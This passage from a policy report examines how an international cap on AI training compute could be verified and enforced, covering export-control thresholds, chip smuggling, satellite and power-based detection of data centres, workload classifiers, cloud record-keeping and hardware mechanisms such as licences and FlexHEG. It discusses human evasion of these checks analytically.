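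In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for sales to China of chips that exceeded a set arithmetic speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The connection threshold was aimed at chips suited to large training clusters, where processors constantly exchange results. NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions, so the company made a version called the A800 with the connection slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It made the H800 by cutting the H100's connection from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. Both versions performed AI arithmetic as fast as the originals, and NVIDIA could sell them in China without a licence.

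The H800's slower connections made training harder, but they did not prevent the Chinese company DeepSeek from training its V3 model on 2,048 of the chips in about two months. According to the technical report DeepSeek published in December 2024, its engineers kept the chips calculating while data travelled between them and limited how many servers handled each token. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula 6ND gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the MIRI limit.

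The department had already changed its rule in October 2023. It dropped the connection test and relied mainly on total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A score of 4,800 or more made a chip subject to export controls, which covered both the A800 and the H800. A second test, of performance relative to chip area, covered some smaller chips that buyers might combine. The MIRI draft uses the same performance measure to define an H100-equivalent. An H100 scores 15,824, so the American threshold is about 0.3 H100-equivalents per chip.

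The revised rule also covered NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card. The rule exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres only if they scored below 4,800, and the RTX 4090 scored about 5,300. NVIDIA replaced it in China with the RTX 4090 D, which had about a tenth fewer processing cores and scored just under the cutoff.

A treaty that set its limit per chip would invite the same response. The covered chip cluster is harder to evade this way because it adds up all the chips in a group, so about 50 RTX 4090s would count the same as 16 H100s. The draft's definition of AI chips also includes other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. But sales monitoring would start at one H100-equivalent, so a patient buyer could collect gaming cards two at a time without triggering it.

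DeepSeek's experience also suggests a weakness in the draft's 25-gigabit test. A limit on connection speed gives developers a reason to learn to train with slower connections. Once they do, the test becomes a poor guide to which chips can work together.

### Smuggled chips and Chinese production

The American controls restrict sales but provide no reliable way to follow a chip afterwards. According to Epoch AI, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated, with significant uncertainty, that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s reached China in 2024 despite the controls. Press reports indicate that smuggling continued in 2025, with shipments worth several billion dollars or at least tens of thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had been smuggled into China by 2025.

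Epoch AI doubts that smuggling amounts to the millions of chips China would need to come close to the big American companies. But whether a cap holds depends on the absolute number of hidden chips. Using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, so one per cent of the lowest estimate in Scher and colleagues' range would be enough for a prohibited run.

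China also makes its own AI chips, and estimates of how many vary widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output.

By April 2026, Huawei had overtaken NVIDIA as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed. Epoch AI attributes this to a pause in official NVIDIA sales after the United States tightened controls on the H20, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market. By April, NVIDIA was also preparing to export the more powerful H200. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing power they rented abroad.

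If China joined a treaty, inspectors could monitor its factories as they would TSMC's. If it stayed out, other countries could refuse to sell it equipment, but its existing factories could keep making unregistered chips. Smuggled chips would be a problem either way, because their owners already have reason to hide them and the original sales records list a different buyer.

### Who owns the existing chips

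Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten put the world total at 20.2 million AI chips, 15.7 million of which Epoch traced to the companies that own them. These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, because Epoch credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents and says this is roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The number of physical chips could be quite different.

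Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies and 3.4 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

This limit is uncertain, partly because the count leaves out a lot of hardware. The data cover only data-centre chips from a few large suppliers, and Epoch AI's breakdown begins in 2022. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, and leave open whether people could use them to break an agreement. Smuggled chips may also be counted as having a known owner if the records still show the company that first bought them.

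Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal which building it is in. When Epoch catalogued large AI data centres from permits, company documents and satellite images, it located only about 15% of the world's total. But it looked only for large sites, and a government could demand information that Epoch could not.

### What satellites and power records can find

A data centre turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, so its cooling equipment is often the clearest sign of it from above. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Their main evidence is a classifier built by Joshua Clymer. In his sample, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts.

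Four sites are a small sample, but the difference has a physical explanation. A site with 10,000 H100s needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building would be unusual.

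A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container and needs only the kind of air conditioners found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but they can still photograph only the outside of a building, and a government can close its airspace to them.

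| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP | Cooling visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | 4 months | Very large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 3 years | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 32 years | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | 320 years | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

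The times in the table follow from Scher and colleagues' assumptions of 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. A developer who kept to a single site of fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents to avoid satellite detection would need more than three years to reach Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP. Enforcement of that cap could therefore rely heavily on satellites. Much smaller sites could break the MIRI limit within weeks, so enforcing it would depend mainly on sales records, inspections and informants.

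Newer chips will make these figures less favourable to inspectors. They perform more operations per unit of electricity, so a site drawing a given amount of power can hold more H100-equivalents.

Electricity records can also help find data centres, which draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that many other businesses also have a steady load. At 10 megawatts these include metal smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 such mines. They cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A site with 100 H100s uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, and the United States has millions of mid-sized businesses.

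Combining the methods narrows the search. A building that looks ordinary from above may use an unusual amount of grid electricity, and a site with its own generator may still need conspicuous cooling. Intercepted internet traffic is less useful, because the chips exchange most training data over a network inside the building. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise from cooling equipment must be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't search a whole country.

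### Deliberate concealment

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten write that with active concealment, even facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out", although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. An operator could generate electricity on site to avoid utility records, put the machines underground to hide them from satellites, dampen their vibrations, and cut the training network off from the internet.

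Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about the largest sites. They argue that an operator could bury a data centre's power lines, but that the digging would take a long time and be visible to satellites. Inspectors could also visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody had converted it into a data centre. Their argument is more convincing for sites built under close observation than for those finished before it began. Scher and colleagues think large secret government facilities probably do not exist yet, but warn that states may build them as they come to see AI as strategically important.

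There is little evidence on either concealment or detection. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody has studied concealment enough to know what it could achieve. They acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis using public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and because they do not publish what they can detect, an operator cannot be sure of staying hidden.

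A large secret data centre needs builders, electricians, technicians and researchers, any of whom might report it. Scher and colleagues propose protecting and rewarding those who do. They expect more people to come forward because a treaty like theirs would probably exist only if worry about AI were widespread. But a smaller site needs fewer staff and leaves fewer records, so an informant is also less likely to expose it.

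### Finding the smaller clusters

A government searching its own territory has powers that a foreign intelligence agency lacks. It can require owners to report their clusters and punish those who do not. It can also demand several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies, interview the people who install cooling systems, and have police pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips. Scher and colleagues rely mainly on these methods for clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents.

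These methods work against a company or a criminal group, but a government that wants to hide its own project controls the police and the records. Other countries would have to rely on their own intelligence, informants and challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites). Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse how the United States and China would check each other's searches.

Scher and colleagues propose to start with the largest clusters. Authorities would begin monitoring those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Because a few large sites hold most of the world's chips, most computing power would be monitored almost at once. Inspectors would go to major data centres on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips before the count.

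If every new chip went straight into a registered facility, the search for existing chips would have to succeed only once. AI chips are typically used for only a few years, so a hidden stock that nobody could replenish would gradually wear out or become outdated.

The draft treaty gives countries 120 days to register their covered clusters, but Scher and colleagues' timetable allows two years to find those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. A hidden cluster of 90 H100s would need about 130 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so its owner could complete five prohibited runs within the two years.

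## Checking what a registered facility trains

An authority can learn from a register how many chips a site has, but registration does not limit what the owner does with them. A registered facility with 10,000 H100s has a peak 16-bit speed of 9.89 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, it would reach the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 2.9 days, 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 FLOP in about 293 days. In a year it could complete about 125 runs at the MIRI limit. To enforce a cap, the authority has to check what the chips are doing or make sure they are off.

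A lower cap requires faster checks. The same facility would need eight years to reach Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP, so even an annual inspection could catch a violation in progress. Under the MIRI limit, the facility could complete a prohibited run in about three days, so an annual inspection could miss it entirely.

### Customer identity and billing records

The least intrusive check uses the billing records that cloud providers already keep, which show how many chips each customer used and for how long. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, proposed that providers also verify the identity of anyone who rents more than a set amount of computing power, as banks do with account holders. Providers could then refuse customers on a government blacklist, or cut them off partway through a job. Ansari rates the use of billing records as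 possible today and identity checks as feasible in the near term.

Billing records show the most computation a customer could have used for training. Someone who rented 100 H100s for 30 days cannot have performed more than 2.6 × 10^23 operations at 16-bit precision, even at full speed. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, point out that a customer can add activity to disguise a job but cannot reduce the operations that training needs. An authority could therefore clear most small customers without seeing their code or data. But if a customer rented 10,000 H100s for a month, the bill would not show whether they were used for a prohibited training run or to run a popular chatbot.

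President Biden's 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report large training runs. Ansari takes the order as a sign that such reporting can work. The order is weak evidence for this, because nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate if customers had a reason to lie. Cloud records also don't cover developers that train on their own chips.

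### Power and network measurement

A meter on a facility's power supply shows at least the scale of the computing, without relying on the owner's records or software. According to Ansari, training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. But a climate simulation can use just as much, and as of April 2026 Ansari knew of no published estimate of how often someone relying on power readings would mistake other work for training.

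Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, made such an estimate from simulated power readings. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results before the next step, so the facility's power use rises and falls about once a second. A chatbot service's power use doesn't have this steady rhythm, because users' requests start and finish at different times.

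The rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so the researchers adapted a method that sonar operators use to follow a tone whose pitch drifts. The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. When the simulated operator did not try to hide, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The researchers also simulated eight ways to disguise training. The most effective hid it in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the method still caught 87% of the disguised runs. Watching longer would have caught almost none of the rest. However, in small experiments on a real chip, the two strongest disguises required 93% and 267% more compute to train an equally good model.

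These results still need testing at a real data centre. The method also assumes that the chips work in step, and other equipment with a regular cycle can trigger a false alarm. An alarm would justify further questions but would not prove that anyone had trained a model, let alone exceeded a cap.

An authority could also record the data that enters and leaves a facility. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture traffic between a data centre and the outside world in a way that both the owner and the authority could trust. The design is schematic, and the device's records would mainly serve as raw evidence for later checks.

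### Classifiers

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories, here training and other work. Ansari cited a classifier that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, from measurements such as power use and network traffic. The users in that data set were not trying to hide anything, and Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against users who were.

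Two months later, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reported a test of this kind. Its classifier used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. The readings do not reveal the model or its training data. Over five rounds, the researchers disguised training in new ways and then retrained the classifier to recognise the disguises. It learned to recognise every disguise it had seen, but did worse on some new ones, especially those designed with knowledge of how it worked.

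The readings reach the authority through software that the owner controls, so the owner could falsify them unless the chip protected them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* by clamping their own sensor around a chip's power cables. Unlike inference, training includes a step that changes the model's parameters. This step depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, and it causes a recognisable dip in power.

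Both classifiers need examples of prohibited work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead recorded the electric current drawn by a chip doing permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. To avoid being flagged, an owner would have to make hidden training resemble the declared work, which is harder than making it look unlike training.

| Study | Evidence | Main result | Result against the hardest disguise |
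|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected when new to the classifier |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 five-second recordings on one H200 | 97% accuracy without disguises | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200 | At least 99.9% of training recordings flagged | At least 99.9% flagged across five disguises |

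Kimpson's figures are the best, but he used a single small model and did not test the method against an owner who adapted the disguise to the detector. The method also needs an honest and complete recording of the permitted work. If the recording omits a kind of permitted work, constant alarms alert the authority to the problem, but if someone has corrupted the recording, the monitor may miss training without any sign of failure. Running a known training job as a test exposes some of these misses, but not all.

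False alarms are a serious problem at data-centre scale. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the 30-second recordings that contained no training. If those errors were spread evenly, a facility with 10,000 chips would produce almost 900,000 false alarms a day. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only after several suspicious readings close together, and it raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Even at that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,000 alarms an hour. An authority would do better to look for alarms that occur on many chips at the same time, since a run that reaches the cap quickly has to use many chips together.

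### Rerunning samples of declared work

Sensors may show that a facility is training something, but not how much of the cap the run has used. The authority needs information about the job itself to work that out. In a recomputation scheme, the owner declares the code, inputs and outputs of each job. The authority picks some jobs at random, reruns them on computers it trusts and compares the results. A match is evidence that the chips did the declared work. If the declared jobs account for all the chips' time, there is no capacity left for a hidden run.

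The comparison is difficult because two chips can get slightly different results from the same calculation, depending on the order in which they add and round numbers. Developers might have to redesign their software to make results repeatable. The computers that rerun the jobs also need access to the model and sometimes to users' data, so the owner must trust their security. In its design brief *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, Lucid Computing gives these as reasons to prefer the rival method it is developing, but accepts that recomputation, done correctly, would offer stronger guarantees.

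### Shavit's training transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a scheme for checking training runs after they happen. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory, which in a large run are only part of the model. A log would keep a hash of the snapshot, a short digital fingerprint that identifies the weights without revealing them.

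The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and read the snapshots of model weights in their logs. For every snapshot, the developer would have to produce a matching transcript. The two sides would then check that retraining from the transcript would lead to the weights in the snapshot. To protect trade secrets, they could do this on neutral computers that both trusted.

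The sample can be small if a prohibited run used many chips. If it used 1,000 of the facility's 10,000 H100s, a random sample of 30 chips would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. A run on 100 chips would require a sample of about 300 for similar confidence, but it would also take 293 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, leaving time for several inspections.

A verified transcript would show the total compute, which a cap limits, as well as what data the developer used and how much of the training was reinforcement learning. A snapshot without a valid transcript would be evidence of an undeclared run. However, inspections would usually come after the run, since Shavit's aim was to detect violations from the previous few months. Inspections may deter a company that fears punishment, but they would not stop a three-day run from producing a model.

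Shavit presented the scheme as a high-level design with unsolved problems. One was how to prove that no other valid transcript could have led to the same snapshot. Another was that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features the scheme needs. In 2026 Ansari still classed such proofs of training as plausible but lacking working prototypes.

### Inspectors and verified shutdown

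Inspectors can count machines, examine cables, question staff and read code. Ansari rates physical inspection as possible now, partly because nuclear inspectors have done similar work for decades. But visits take a lot of labour and cannot cover every hour. An inspector who approves a program before a run also needs a way to know that the chips later run that program. Sensors or recomputation could check this between visits.

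A shutdown is much easier to verify, because nobody has to distinguish training from inference. The 10,000 H100s in the example use about 10 megawatts when busy. If the whole site draws only 0.1 megawatts, it cannot be running more than about 100 H100s. Inspectors would have to find every power source, including on-site generators, and make sure nobody removed the chips. Shutdown would make a poor routine check, because the owner would lose all lawful use of the facility.

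### Limiting data flow between racks

A facility could also stay open for inference under physical limits that make large-scale training impractical. A chatbot service mostly receives and sends text, which amounts to little data. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange far more data, including corrections to billions of parameters. Limiting the connections between racks (cabinets of chips) could therefore slow training severely while still allowing the facility to handle users' requests.

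Lucid Computing proposes to divide a data centre into groups of chips just large enough to run an existing frontier model. Its example is a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips with a one-gigabit-per-second limit on data passing in or out. The company estimates that this limit is at least twice what the rack would need for the most data-heavy inference. A router would assign requests to racks at random, so that one rack could not easily send data to another. The operator would have to move web searches, code execution and other tools outside the racks.

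The company estimates that training a model ten times the size of current frontier models would take at least 350 times as many chip-hours under these limits. The estimate is for the company's own product and comes from an AI-generated analysis. When the company published the brief, it had not built the system or tested it against people trying to get around it.

Part of the claimed penalty comes from memory. A rack sized to run today's largest models could not hold everything needed to train one ten times larger, so many racks would have to exchange data constantly. That reasoning does not apply to smaller models. At the speed Lucid Computing assumes for a rack, one rack working alone would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 40 days. The design could help enforce a high cap such as Aguirre's, but it would do little to enforce one as low as MIRI's.

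Ansari considers external limits on networking feasible in the near term, but found no quantitative study of which limit would stop frontier training while still permitting other large computing jobs. Methods for training over the internet are also reducing how much data chips need to exchange.

### Reinforcement learning

Training and inference are easiest to tell apart in pre-training, where every chip in the run helps update the parameters. In reinforcement learning, a classifier could correctly label the chips that generate attempts as doing inference, even though they are part of a training run. Gargiulo and Kulp's training recordings include several forms of fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, so their accuracy figure is weak evidence of how well a classifier would work in this case.

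Limits on data flow also work less well for reinforcement learning, because an attempt the model writes during training takes up little more space than an answer to a user. Training still differs from serving users, since the developer has to update the model and send the new weights to the chips that generate attempts. For the six-trillion-parameter model in Lucid Computing's example, sending a full copy through a one-gigabit link would take about 13 hours. The limit would therefore slow some reinforcement learning, but how much would depend on the training method. Lucid Computing's design is aimed mainly at pre-training.

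The facility with 10,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in seven hours. If the authority treated all inference as possible training, any busy chatbot service of that size would appear to break the rule every day. To distinguish ordinary inference from training, the authority would have to know whether the outputs went to users or back into training, which requires job records, recomputation or access to the code.

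### Splitting a run across cloud providers

A developer could also split a training run across different cloud providers so that each job stays below a reporting threshold. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reports to the authorities.

A developer could divide a training run above the cap into jobs too small to require approval or monitoring. According to *BLOOM* (2022), BLOOM's developers trained the model on 384 NVIDIA A100s in a French public supercomputer for about three and a half months. The run used about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Ansari cites a RAND analysis which found that the run could in theory have appeared as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP, each occupying those chips for less than two days. BLOOM is below the MIRI cap, but the draft treaty requires approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 FLOP. None of the 58 jobs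 would have exceeded that threshold.

The usual answer is to require providers to share their records. Under Seferis and Fist's proposal, each provider would identify its customers and report to a central body any job that might be training. That body would add up each customer's jobs over time, so splitting a run into consecutive pieces would not reduce the total. It would also combine jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. Reporting would start well below the legal threshold in order to catch the pieces. Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 FLOP for an American threshold of 10^26. The same ratio under the MIRI cap would mean reporting every job above 10^22 FLOP.

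Heim and Egan also recommend that providers share information about customers who approach a threshold. Competition law may restrict what rivals can tell one another, so they suggest a cryptographic method that would let a provider learn only whether one of its own large customers was also using a lot of computing power elsewhere. They recommend that the government collect regional figures on smaller users every six months to look for unusual growth.

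Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, but they base this on assumptions about what providers can record and have not tested it on real customers. They also assume that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training. But a run at the MIRI limit needs only about 1,000 H100s for a month, so many more providers would probably have to take part, in every country where a developer could rent chips. Providers would also need to know who really controlled each account, or the central body could not add together all the jobs run by the same developer.

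Seferis and Fist acknowledge another weakness in the method for jobs that run at the same time. If developers learned to train parts of a model almost independently, the jobs might exchange too little data for anyone to recognize them as parts of the same training run.

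## Limits built into the chip

A hardware-enabled mechanism would put the check in the chip or in a device attached to it, whereas sensors and inspections check the chip from the outside. The mechanism could stop a prohibited run before the model was finished. However, most proposed mechanisms act on one chip at a time, and a training cap applies to a whole run, which may use thousands of chips.

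### Counting operations

The simplest mechanism is a counter that tracks how many operations the chip performs. Ansari reports that the H100 already counts its floating-point operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. Firmware could halt the chip when the count reaches a limit. It could also send the total to an authority with a digital signature, which shows that the message came from the holder of a particular secret key and that nobody altered it.

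One chip's total operation count is a poor guide to the size of a training run. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a single H100 would need about 32 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a counter set to stop it at that total would have no practical effect. A thousand H100s could complete a run of that size in 12 days with 10^21 FLOP each. A limit of 10^21 FLOP per chip would stop that run, but it would also shut down a chip that had spent 12 days answering chatbot users. To enforce a cap, the authority would need to know which chips had worked on the same model and add up only the operations they had performed for it.

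### Licences that run out

An offline licence lets a chip do a set amount of work, after which it stops until the owner supplies a new licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version. The regulator writes a small file containing the chip's identification number, a licence number and an allowance, then signs it with a private key. The owner can request the file by email and load it onto a chip that has no internet connection.

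When the chip starts, its firmware checks that the signature is genuine, that the identification number matches and that the licence number is higher than any used before. It then records the licence number, so that nobody can use the file twice, and adds the allowance to a meter that counts down while the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence.

Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits, because he wanted to switch chips on or off rather than control what they did. His example licence permits 10^15 cycles, which would last an H100 about six days. About 1,850 H100s, each with one such licence, could together perform 10^24 FLOP before the licences ran out.

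Other versions would count different things or be less strict. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences for a set number of operations or memory transfers, after which the chip would stop or slow down. Ansari cites a RAND scheme in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. Even 1% could be too much under a low cap, since 100,000 H100s slowed to that level would together be as fast as 1,000 normal ones.

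A licence could enforce a cap on a whole training run only through the regulator's decisions. The regulator could ask what each group of chips was for, add up the licences for each job and refuse any that would exceed the cap. But Petrie's design does not tie a licence to the declared job, so an owner could request licences to run a chatbot and use them for training.

Licences would work better for a general halt. If the regulator stopped issuing them, every covered chip would stop once its allowance ran out, whatever it was doing. Al Ramiah and colleagues include licences in their "pause button" for this reason. Owners might stockpile licences to prepare for a pause, so Petrie suggests that the regulator issue a new licence only after receiving signed proof that the chip has used its previous one.

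### Fixed sets

A fixed set limits how many chips can work closely together. The manufacturer or a regulator would approve a group of chips, often called a pod, and each chip would open fast connections only to others in its pod and slow ones to any other chip. Ansari describes one proposal, made in response to a US Commerce Department request, to keep connections outside the pod below one gigabyte per second, about a third of the MIRI draft's threshold for treating networked chips as one cluster.

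Grouping chips into fixed pods limits the speed of a training run, but it limits the run's total compute only if the pod is too small to reach the cap in a practical time. Eight H100s would need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but a pod of 1,000 would need only 12 days. Pods of 1,000 could therefore support a high cap such as Aguirre's, but not a low one. The mechanism also assumes that slow connections between pods make it impractical to train across them, and new training methods have weakened that assumption.

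### Location checks

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable message, which the chip signs with its own key and sends back. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. If the server were in Kuala Lumpur, the chip could not be in China. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not closer, because the signal cannot travel faster than light.

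Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated location verification on H100s. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

A location check could help an authority keep registered chips in registered facilities, but it does not measure training. A check accurate only to within hundreds of kilometres cannot identify a building, so the authority would need a trusted server at the facility or an inspector to do that. A hidden chip might keep computing without ever responding to a check, unless its firmware blocked computation after a missed one.

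### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG that could connect the records of many chips. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could record, encrypt or block it. If sensors detected an attempt to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

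Guarantee processors could confirm one another's identity and combine their signed records. If 1,000 chips trained a model together, they could add up their operations and produce one statement that the run had used less than 10^24 FLOP. The authority would not need to see the exact total, the model or the data. The owner could also prove that no run on a given group of chips had ever exceeded the cap.

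The devices could also enforce the cap by blocking further training once it reached the limit, unless an agreed number of governments signed an approval. FlexHEG is the only one of these mechanisms that would apply to a whole training run by design.

FlexHEG devices would enforce the cap only if the whole training run stayed on them. A developer could otherwise train a model up to the cap, copy the weights to older chips and continue training there. To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues propose encrypting the weights so that only other approved devices can read them. The design would not stop a run that took place entirely on other chips. The researchers expect that some people will always be able to get such chips, so they say FlexHEG could probably govern only the most compute-intensive AI development. Much of what the MIRI cap forbids is well below that level.

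The devices would also need rules for recognising a prohibited run. A guarantee processor has access to far more information than a power sensor, but Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that it can distinguish permitted from prohibited work only where the computations differ. Reinforcement learning would therefore remain difficult to recognise.

Governments would have to trust a device that none of them built alone. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the design to be open to inspection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing the published design with physical scans of randomly selected chips. Each device might have to install an update every three months or stop working, which would let governments fix faults and change the rules.

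The original *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip. In the 2025 report, Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through a second processor.

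### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's April 2026 paper assesses 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verifying claims and seven for enforcement. They include functions built into chips and administrative measures such as export controls. Some fall into more than one category, depending on the version.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, physical inspection, export controls |
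| Near term | Location checks in software, customer identity checks, chip registries |
| Needs research and development | Operation counters, proofs of training, FlexHEG, hardware-enforced licences, off-switches |
| Speculative | Fixed sets built into chips, training runs that need several governments' cryptographic approval |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. A government regulating its own companies can start with billing records and identity checks, because it can investigate and punish companies that lie. Rival states cannot rely on each other's records. For a treaty, Ansari recommends operation counters, proofs of training, FlexHEG and off-switches, together with inspections and control of the supply chain. Of these, only inspections and some monitoring of chip factories are possible now. The maturity ratings reflect Ansari's own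 reading of published work, so chip companies or intelligence agencies could be further ahead.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that leading firms could develop adequate security in 18 months to four years. Ansari cites the same researchers as estimating that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If serious work began at the end of 2026, wide deployment would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari estimates that by about 2032 (pessimistically) or about 2036 (optimistically), chip production will have spread too widely for a few governments to impose the mechanisms.

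### Firmware and chips already sold

Petrie proposed a faster way to deliver offline licensing, through a firmware update. He estimated in 2024 that this could take less than a year, because the H100 appeared to have the necessary security features. The chip accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and it can block a return to older versions.

A limit in firmware is partly a software control, so it has some of software's weaknesses. If NVIDIA signed a version with a serious flaw, owners who never installed the fix could exploit it indefinitely. Someone who stole the signing key, or bribed an employee with access to it, could produce firmware with no limit and share the file with other owners. But unlike a copy of PGP, the file would be useless without the chips.

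Circuits are harder to change than firmware. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each chip. Each block would disable some essential function unless it found a valid licence, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that so small a block has room for protection against electrical attacks. Unlike firmware errors, design errors in fixed circuits cannot be repaired after the chip is sold.

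No one can add circuits to the millions of chips already in use. A firmware update could reach some of them, but the owner would have to install it. Petrie suggests making the update compulsory, or a condition of the warranty and of future purchases. These measures would work on a cloud company that wanted next year's chips, but not on the owner of a hidden, smuggled cluster.

Petrie and colleagues propose fitting seals and cameras to existing servers, or using the network card as the guarantee processor for a whole server. An authority could do this only to servers it had already found. For several years, then, chips with built-in limits would have to operate alongside a large stock of chips without them.

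### NVIDIA's mining limiter

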